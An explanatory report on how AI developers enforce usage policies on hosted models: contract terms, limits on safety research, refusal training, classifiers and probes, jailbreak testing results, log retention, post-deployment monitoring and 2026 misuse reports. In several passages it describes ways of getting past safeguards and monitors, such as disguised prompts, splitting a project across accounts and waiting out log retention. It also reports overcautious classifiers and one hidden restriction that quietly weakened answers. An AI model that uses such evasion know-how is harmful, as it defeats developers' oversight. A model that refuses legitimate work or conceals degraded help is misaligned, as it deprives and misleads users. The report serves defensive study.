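Most of these obstacles matter much less when the developer hosts the model. The developer can stop producing answers for a user without owning copyright in them, and preemption limits the claims a court will hear but does not require a company to serve anyone. Doubts about whether a user agreed to the terms also matter less, because API customers have to open an account. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers with closed models can enforce their terms in practice by revoking access. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned a developer's account without having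 to prove a breach in court first. The developer had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group that supported him.

A developer's freedom to turn customers away has limits. Henderson and Lemley note that US antitrust courts are warier of a company that serves only customers who promise not to compete than of one that refuses to deal. Closing an account also does not compensate anyone or recall text already in circulation, and the developer must first notice the breach. A banned user may come back under another name, but if the user breaks through a login control to do so, the developer has a much stronger legal claim than for a breach of the usage policy alone.

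The argument about preemption also depends on where the customer is. OpenAI's agreement places customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK under Irish law, and disputes would go to an arbitrator or the Dublin courts, so the US cases would not settle them. Henderson and Lemley themselves say that some terms may be enforceable even in the United States, particularly in courts that follow *ProCD*.

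They advise legislators to ban harmful uses by statute, because companies alone write their terms of use and decide when to enforce them. They concede that these terms can prohibit some harmful uses that US law cannot. The First Amendment stops the government from banning much hate speech, but a company can refuse to let its model produce it.

### The ban on unsolicited safety testing

OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and getting round its safeguards. Outside researchers often have to do these things. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher asks for that help in many ways, and the requests look the same as an attacker's. OpenAI does not define "unsolicited", which presumably covers any testing it has not invited. In the same policy, it allows customers to use its models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its rules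 on training other models.

The limits of permitted evaluation are unclear. The recruitment firm can presumably check whether its own tool gives lower scores to CVs with women's names. An academic who wants to run the same check on the underlying model can be less sure it is allowed, since discrimination is a safety problem in the ordinary sense of "safety". Someone who tries to get bomb-making instructions out of the model, even to report the flaw, clearly risks losing access.

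Klyman reports that none of seven major developors had a comprehensive exemption for researchers in 2024. Platforms could slow down or close researchers' accounts just as they could anyone else's, and he argues that this discourages people from testing models by attacking them. Henderson and Lemley add that such terms may deter honest researchers without stopping bad actors. An academic needs continued access and publishes under a real name, while a criminal can ignore the terms and open another account.

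Midjourney, an image-generation company, warned in its terms of service that if users knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers were then testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted material, and Midjourney removed the term after they objected. In 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a new model reveal its hidden reasoning. Neither example shows how much research people abandoned in response, which is hard to measure.

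Researchers have responded by asking for a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish research done in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and colleagues, is one such proposal, cited by Henderson and Lemley. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Researchers and the US Department of Justice also raised the issue with the Copyright Office, because US copyright law forbids breaking certain technical locks. The Office decided that AI researchers needed no exemption, since getting round a model's safeguards does not count as breaking such a lock.

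That decision and *Van Buren* make a lawsuit against a researcher less likely to succeed, but neither stops a developer from closing the researcher's account. For hosted models, a safe harbour would therefore have to protect access as well as rule out lawsuits. Developers reasonably worry that attackers would then also claim to be testing. Developers could vet researchers in advance, as they already vet security professionals, but they would then be choosing who may look for faults in their own products. An independent body could vet researchers instead, though developers would have to trust it with access to their most capable models.

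## Technical limits on requests and answers

A usage policy works only if customers obey it or the developer notices when they don't. Technical limits can stop a harmful answer before anyone receives it, and developers combine several because each one sometimes fails. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research institute GovAI, separates safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse, from safeguards around it, such as monitoring and access control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar combination of trained behaviour, blocking and monitoring.

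### Refusals trained into the model

After a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on examples of good and bad answers. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the good answer is to decline. The same model then takes in the whole conversation and returns a refusal, a partial answer without the dangerous details, or a full answer. Screening requests this way adds almost nothing to the cost of serving them, because no second model has to run.

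Trained refusals are weak against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that a Claude model without further protection refused 14% of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The model probably refuses plainly worded requests much more often.

Refusals can also get worse from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5. Safety instructions in Anthropic's own chat service improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Developers who use the API write their own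 standing instructions, so their products may not get the same benefit.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. *RefusalBench* tested 19 models on identical biology prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API, a difference the study attributes mainly to the API rather than the models' weights. Three models failed to refuse even the 15 prompts that every model should have refused.

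### Classifiers on the request and the answer

A request classifier scores the customer's text for likely harm. If the score passes a threshold, the API blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model. An answer classifier does the same with the model's output. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more legitimate work.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained both kinds of classifier from a written "constitution", a list of permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training generated questions and answers in each category. The researchers then translated and reworded them, added automated attacks, and mixed in harmless text from contractors. When a new danger appears, the developer can revise the list and retrain the classifiers.

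The answer classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful and updates this prediction with every token. It can therefore stop an answer partway, so customers can start reading before the whole text is ready.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some extracted part of the information. The test also exposed an ordinary software bug that sometimes let the API send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

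That version refused too many legitimate requests for everyday use. The researchers then built a more practical one, aimed at chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on it using jailbreak attempts kept out of its training. The guarded model refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without the guard. Refusals of real traffic on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to produce answers rose by 23.7%. These results are good, but people spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier version, not this one.

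### The cheaper 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, addresses two weaknesses of the earlier classifiers. The classifier that checked answers did not see the question, so it could miss a harmful answer written in disguised language. The classifiers also took a lot of computing power to run. Disguising the language can also make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two such attacks to science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

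The first change was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It worked better than the older pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. The second change was to screen exchanges first with a classifier that needs less compute. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage, because the first classifier only passed suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier for a closer look.

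The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each of the model's activations (the numbers inside the model as it writes) by a learned weight and adds up the results. During training, the researchers averaged this score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not count as proof of harm. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

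If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold for blocking is 1, the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2. The final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the answer continues. Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a separate comparison, however, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

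Paid testers tried to get each design to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, a serious break is any method that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Production requests refused | Added computing, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
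| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly uses much less computing. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of requests, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% refusal rate from 2025, but the older pair in their table refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

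The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious break, which took 30 hours. The same number of attempts would have produced between one and two serious breaks at the rate for the two-stage design without a probe, so chance could explain the difference. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answers from that two-stage design either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A paid programme can therefore miss attacks that a determined specialist would find.

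### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks (methods that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But for some models and kinds of misuse, its experts needed more and more time to find one. Between two generations of models, the time rose from minutes to several hours.

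Later systems may be harder to break. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak for cyber tasks. But the company suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a better comparison between developers. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found no such method for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, a method that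 worked in every field tested cost $58, and one limited to cyber tasks cost $24. The estimates assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools but little skill, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this at 1.4% for chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a person learns from failures and the developer may close the account.

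A successful jailbreak does not always give the attacker anything useful. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Their report led to the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others can find the method. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar scale in November.

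### Safety margins and wrongful refusals

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The classifiers then block a request close to the forbidden area even if an attacker has disguised it slightly, and a minor jailbreak may reach only the harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

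After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. That figure does not cover attacks nobody has reported yet. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

By September, Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they still triggered more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic also began to let all Fable users look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by a software blogger (paddo, 2026), cites this result from a footnote in Anthropic's results.

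Even a low average refusal rate can burden some customers heavily. One blocked request in 2,000 hardly matters to most customers, but a virologist may find most of a day's work blocked. A developer can reduce this problem by improving its classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier.

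### Request quotas and withheld capabilities

A rate limit counts an account's requests or tokens and rejects or delays those above a cap. It costs almost nothing to run and doesn't require judging content. But it also rejects or delays requests from legitimate customers with sudden heavy demand, such as the recruitment firm when an employer uploads thousands of CVs at once.

Rate limits slow automated attacks but rarely stop a patient attacker. At 50 requests a minute, one account could send all 198,000 attempts from the test of the 2026 classifiers in under three days. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. Limits protect more when the developer lowers them or suspends the account after repeated suspicious requests. The number of requests matters more to a rival that wants to train its own model on the answers, because training takes a great many answers.

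A developer can also withhold a feature altogether, for example by hiding the model's reasoning or by not using its strongest model for certain subjects. When Fable 5's classifiers detected cyber work, they sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that this brought Fable 5's performance on cyber tests down to about the level of Opus 4.8. Customers then get an answer instead of a refusal, without giving attackers help that wasn't already available elsewhere. But the weaker model also needs good safeguards. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 succeeded on the fallback model.

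Customers may object more strongly if the developer hides the restriction. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with building advanced language models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to enforce its terms against the people most willing to break them. The company soon apologised and made the limit visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. But customers who don't know about a restriction cannot appeal it, and may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work.

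### Screening what customers teach the model

Fine-tuning raises a different problem because the customer changes the model itself. Before training, the developer can use a classifier to check the customer's examples for forbidden content, then accept or reject the file. After training, the developer can send the new model a set of harmful requests and withhold the model if it answers too many.

Screening a customer's training examples and testing the model after training both take computing power and time, and both can reject legitimate work. A company that wants a model to recognise hate speech, for instance, has to supply examples of it. Screening alone is not enough, because a set of examples can weaken a model's refusals even if each one looks harmless. A customer can weaken them by accident when training the model to follow instructions more readily. Testing after training also does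 not cover every request the customer might later send.

Separate classifiers still work on a fine-tuned model, because the customer has not changed them. A probe may need retesting, because fine-tuning changes the activations it reads. Sharma, Cunningham and their colleagues had testers attack models that Anthropic had trained, so their results do not show how well either safeguard works on models that customers have fine-tuned. A cautious developer can decline to offer fine-tuning on its most capable models.

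### Rules that the text cannot settle

All these measurements cover a small part of a typical usage policy. The Anthropic classifiers were built for weapons information, which a reader can usually recognise in a text. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that scores models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. The company limited the index to harms with no legitimate use that almost everybody condemns. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context.

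Many contract terms depend on facts outside the conversation. The following examples come from OpenAI's current policy.

| Rule | What the developer can read | What decides whether the customer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons development | Instructions for making a nerve agent | Usually the text itself |
| No inferring of sensitive attributes | A request to guess an applicant's ethnicity | Usually the text itself |
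| Tailored legal advice needs a professional's involvement | The advice | Whether a licensed lawyer takes part |
| High-stakes employment actions need human review | A score for a CV | What the employer does with the score |
| Law enforcement use needs approval | Perhaps a police case file | Who the customer is and whether OpenAI approved the use |

Suppose two employers use the recruitment firm's tool. At one, a manager reads every CV and treats the score as a second opinion. At the other, software rejects every applicant who scores below 6. The developer receives the same job description, CV and instruction from both, and the model returns the same score and reasons. No classifier can distinguish the two uses, however accurate it is, because the difference arises after the answer leaves the developer's servers.

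The developer could refuse to score any CVs, but that would block employers who follow the rule. It could require the firm to declare in each request that a person will review the result, but the firm's software could add that statement automatically. A warning in the answer might help a careful manager, though the firm can delete it before anyone sees it. The rule on legal advice has the same problem, which helps explain why models have answered legal and medical questions that their developers' terms restricted. Enforcing such rules requires evidence from outside the text, such as an audit of the firm or a complaint from an applicant.

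Some rules can be only partly checked from the request itself. A request to exploit a software flaw shows what the work is, but not whether the system's owner has agreed to a test. An attacker can lie if the model asks, so vetting the customer helps more here than a better classifier would.

Even when the full text would reveal a harmful project, someone can divide it into parts that each look innocent and send them in separate conversations, from separate accounts or to different developers' models. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can catch some of these attempts, but it cannot connect parts from different conversations. Blocking every part that could belong to a harmful project would mean refusing many ordinary chemistry and programming requests. Developers therefore also search stored requests for patterns after the models have answered.

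## Monitoring traffic after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and examining evidence of how people use a released model and what effects that use has. It usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but the developer can use the evidence to close accounts and improve the classifiers that block later requests.

### What developers keep, and for how long

A provider can compare a request with earlier ones only if it has kept them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most features of its API, but it keeps none for some, such as transcribing speech. Anthropic also normally deletes API requests and answers within 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it can keep text that its classifiers flag as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.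 An automatic flag seems to be enough, so a harmless exchange flagged by mistake may be kept as long as a harmful one.

Google's rules differ between its services. Its *Additional usage policies* sets a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API. Google Cloud has separate rules, which appear in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For most of its own models on that platform, Google logs prompts only when a classifier detects something that needs investigation. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. These customers are probably mainly large companies, which would mean that Google monitors some of its biggest customers least.

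Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee told a customer that Azure kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not access them (Singh, 2025).

| Service | What the company stores for monitoring by default | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Requests, answers, classifier results | Up to 30 days |
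| Anthropic API | Requests and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, flagged text | Requests and answers; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | Requests, added context, answers | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious requests only | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol | All requests and answers | Up to 30 days |
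| Azure OpenAI (2025) | Requests and answers | Up to 30 days |

An attacker can wait out these retention periods. If someone asks one question in January and the next in March, a developer that keeps logs for 30 days can read only the March question, unless a classifier flagged the earlier one.

### Legal limits on storing and reading logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for handling personal data, to collect it for a specified purpose, and to keep it no longer than necessary for that purpose. It does not set a fixed retention period, so a developer has to choose one and justify it.

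The CVs in the recruitment firm's requests are personal data. The employer decides why to process them, which makes it the "controller", the party with the main duties under the GDPR. The firm and the developer usually act on the employer's behalf, as "processors". But a developer that reads logs to enforce its own usage policy has its own purpose, so it may become a controller for that work and need a separate legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the applicants' interest in privacy. Applicants have probably never heard of the developer, so routine reading of the logs is harder to justify than reading them to investigate a suspected attack.

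Other duties restrict who may read the text. A law firm's requests may contain privileged material, and a bank's may contain information that could move share prices. OpenAI lets customers store their data in Europe only if it has approved them for an arrangement that limits what its abuse logs hold or who may read them. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can still store and read some customers' flagged requests to particular models after notifying them in writing.

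Courts can order providers to keep logs they would otherwise delete. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve such output logs in the copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order covered ordinary API customers as well as ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention terms both make exceptions for legal requirements, so a customer cannot treat 30 days as a guaranteed maximum.

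### Flags, linked accounts and human review

Once the API has sent an answer, automated systems can examine the stored exchange again. Speed matters less then, so the developer can use a slower model and compare requests from several days. The developer can also set a lower threshold for flagging an exchange than for blocking one, because a false flag doesn't interrupt the customer's work. Google's systems scan Gemini API traffic for content such as harassment and dangerous material, and Google may send a project to human reviewers if the suspicious activity continues.

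Investigators then look for connections. OpenAI (2025) says it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one such pattern. The people behind one group of accounts wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese but asked for comments that sounded like ordinary Americans complaining that data centres raised electricity prices. They hid their location with VPNs, which route traffic through another country. They also uploaded a report on how to set up social media accounts that the platforms would not detect.

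OpenAI found the generated comments on X. It linked a different group of ChatGPT accounts to X users who falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those users appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly shared posts by accounts that had. Users from both sets also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI concluded that the two sets probably belonged to one network. It also found an overlap with an older Chinese operation but judged the evidence too weak to prove a connection.

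Much of this evidence came from public posts, which OpenAI could not have found in its own logs. Influence campaigns are unusually easy to trace this way because their operators have to publish something. Someone who uses a model to plan a fraud may leave nothing public to compare with the logs.

Investigators can also misidentify who is using an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes criminals who stole a company's AI API keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, so the developer can detect the thief only through a change in that customer's usual behaviour.

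Human reviewers decide whether a flag is right. At Google, authorised employees confirm or correct the classifier's judgement according to written guidelines. On Google Cloud, they may also ask the customer for an explanation. For example, a recruitment firm that submits thousands of CVs with names and home addresses could appear to be compiling files on private individuals, and the firm could easily explain why it has them. Microsoft may capture only a sample of the flagged exchanges for review, so some flags may never reach a person.

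A developer can retrain its classifiers on both confirmed cases and false flags. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each case in its September report. Google promises not to train any AI model on text it logs for abuse monitoring. Read literally, that includes classifiers, although Google's staff could still use what they learned to write new rules or test examples.

### Why most flags can be wrong

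Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. In an invented example, customers send 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 break the rules. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate requests. A slower model then checks every flag and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones.

| Requests per day (invented figures) | Break the rules | Legitimate |
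|---|---|---|
| Customers send | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Detector flags | 950 | About 100,000 |
| Slower model confirms | 855 | About 1,000 |

With the detector alone, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If each flag took five minutes to review, the developer would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. The slower model reduces the number of flags to about 1,855, of which 46% are correct, and 20 reviewers could check them all. But the two steps together miss 145 of the 1,000 violations.

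The calculation assumes that the detector and the slower model make independent errors, but they probably don't, because both read the same text. A harmless question about growing a virus may trigger both for the same reason. If the slower model wrongly confirmed 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 10,000 would remain, and only 8% of the confirmed flags would be correct. The errors may also coincide on harmful requests, since one disguised well enough to nearly escape the detector is more likely to get past the slower model.

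The invented rate of false flags is not especially pessimistic. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers for weapons information refused 0.05% of real requests in their trial. At that rate, 100 million requests a day would lead to 50,000 daily refusals for one narrow subject, though some would be justified.

Counting flags by account helps to identify misuse. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, an account that sends 1,000 legitimate requests a day would get about one false flag a day, so a similar account with 20 stands out. A virology laboratory would also stand out, because its legitimate requests are about a subject that triggers false flags. Vetting customers therefore also makes monitoring easier, because the provider knows which accounts have a legitimate reason to be flagged often.

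### Summaries that conceal individual users

A classifier only finds what its designers told it to look for. To learn about uses nobody anticipated, a developer could have staff read chats at random, but that would invade users' privacy. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to summarise how people use Claude without exposing individual chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, describes how it works:

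1. A language model reads each chat and writes a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
2. Clio groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It removes clusters that contain too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats, and summarises the rest.
4. Another model grades each summary from 1, if it contains direct identifiers such as names, to 5, if it contains only general details.

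The original system also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy so that staff can browse them. Suppose 300 hiring managers ask Claude to compare CVs with job descriptions. Anthropic's staff might see a cluster called "assess job applicants" without seeing any applicant's name. If a neighbouring cluster consisted of requests to guess applicants' ethnicity, Anthropic would have found a problem that nobody had built a classifier for.

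Clio's protections, like the two checks in the worked example, can fail together. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on the system, acknowledges that personal information might then get through several stages. A summary might also reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying any one member. Anthropic's tests suggested that such leaks were unlikely, and the company said it would audit the protections regularly. *CLIOPATRA* tests whether an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries. The minimum cluster size, for instance, protects a rare chat only if nobody can add enough similar chats to lift its cluster over the threshold.

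The same minimum makes Clio better at spotting trends than at catching a small group, because ten spies with an unusual project may never form a cluster large enough to appear.

Newer systems look for misuse directly while limiting what the developer's staff can read. For one of its cyber models, Google turns logged text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that can show when requests are similar. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems search across a customer's related requests. The text either stays on the customer's infrastructure or is stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of the suspected misuse, while the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*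 describes a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic's systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer's staff for review.

These designs suit a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen its credentials, because the bank has a strong incentive to investigate and its employees already have permission to see the data. The designs are much weaker if the customer itself is breaking the rules, because the customer's own employee reviews the flag. OpenAI can still act on its limited signal, but in the worked example more than half of the confirmed flags were false, and OpenAI's reviewers could not open the text to find out which ones. A wrongly accused customer can share its text to appeal.

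### What the 2026 threat reports describe

Several AI companies publish reports on misuse they have found. Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. It describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic connects to the group Midnight Blizzard. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The operators also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

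They reached some victims by taking over the guest Wi-Fi of hotels. Microsoft's threat researchers had reported on this method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Their report lends some support to Anthropic's account, because Microsoft can observe attacks on computers and email accounts that Anthropic cannot. However, the two companies may have exchanged information.

Other cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The second suspect also copied login tokens from more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

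Anthropic could describe these attacks in such detail because the attackers had Claude carry out much of the work. Its logs are therefore good evidence of what the attackers did through Claude, but weaker evidence for Anthropic's broader claim that AI has closed the gap between state-backed teams and lone operators, since nobody knows how far the same people would have got with other tools. Monitoring can also come late, as in several of these cases, where the attackers had already taken the data when Anthropic cut them off.

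OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center, which recruited people in Latin America. These recruits apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

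According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. The reports were valuable evidence because, as Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, they gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. They need to be read with caution, because people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate their success.

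The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names at about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign ran for about 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans. The operators may not have used ChatGPT for all of that time.

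OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread. In June it put the Chinese network behind the false claims about stolen ChatGPT data in Category 1, because the network was active on only one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. Dark Clark, which it put in Category 5, was the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The rating covers the whole operation, including its human employees and its contacts with news outlets, so it does not measure how much ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI concluded that the October operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

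An earlier case supports that conclusion. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, concerned accounts that promoted a supposed community of experts called the International Burke Institute. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website had been copied from elsewhere, and that OpenAI's models had not generated the site's content. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, regards it as unresolved whether such campaigns change anybody's mind.

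### Misuse that nobody detected

Threat reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but they cannot show how common misuse is because they leave out everything the developer missed. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren’t typical misuse" and says it chose the most notable and novel ones. If next year's report contains twice as many cases, misuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or Anthropic may have decided to publish more.

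The reports probably overrepresent careless people. The Russian operators wrote their internal reports in ChatGPT, and the Chinese operators uploaded their strategy. A more disciplined group would give a hosted model only innocuous tasks and do the rest elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, so each developer may see only part of it. OpenAI has also described Chinese operations that emphasise running open-weight models on the operators' own computers, where no developer keeps a log.

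A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period, apart from one distillation case, in which someone used a model's answers to train another model. Strong safeguards may explain this, as Anthropic suggests. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, near the end of the period, and few customers had access to Mythos. Some attackers may also have succeeded unnoticed.

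When misuse is rare, it is impractical for a developer to estimate how much it misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged requests. In the worked example, 145 violations remain among nearly 100 million requests, so reviewers would have to read about 690,000 requests on average to find one. It is more practical to have testers send harmful requests from accounts that the monitoring team doesn't know about, and count how many the team catches. If the team catches 60 of 100, the developer can estimate a detection rate of roughly 60% for attacks of that kind. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the testers imitate real attackers, and it doesn't cover methods the testers did not think of.

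## What the developer cannot see in its customers' products

A developer can see from API traffic what customers asked and what the model answered, but not what anyone did with the answer. In the recruitment example, the developer can read the job description, the CV, the score and the reasons for as long as it keeps the logs. It doesn't learn whom the employer rejected, whether a manager read the CV first, or whether the rejections were discriminatory.

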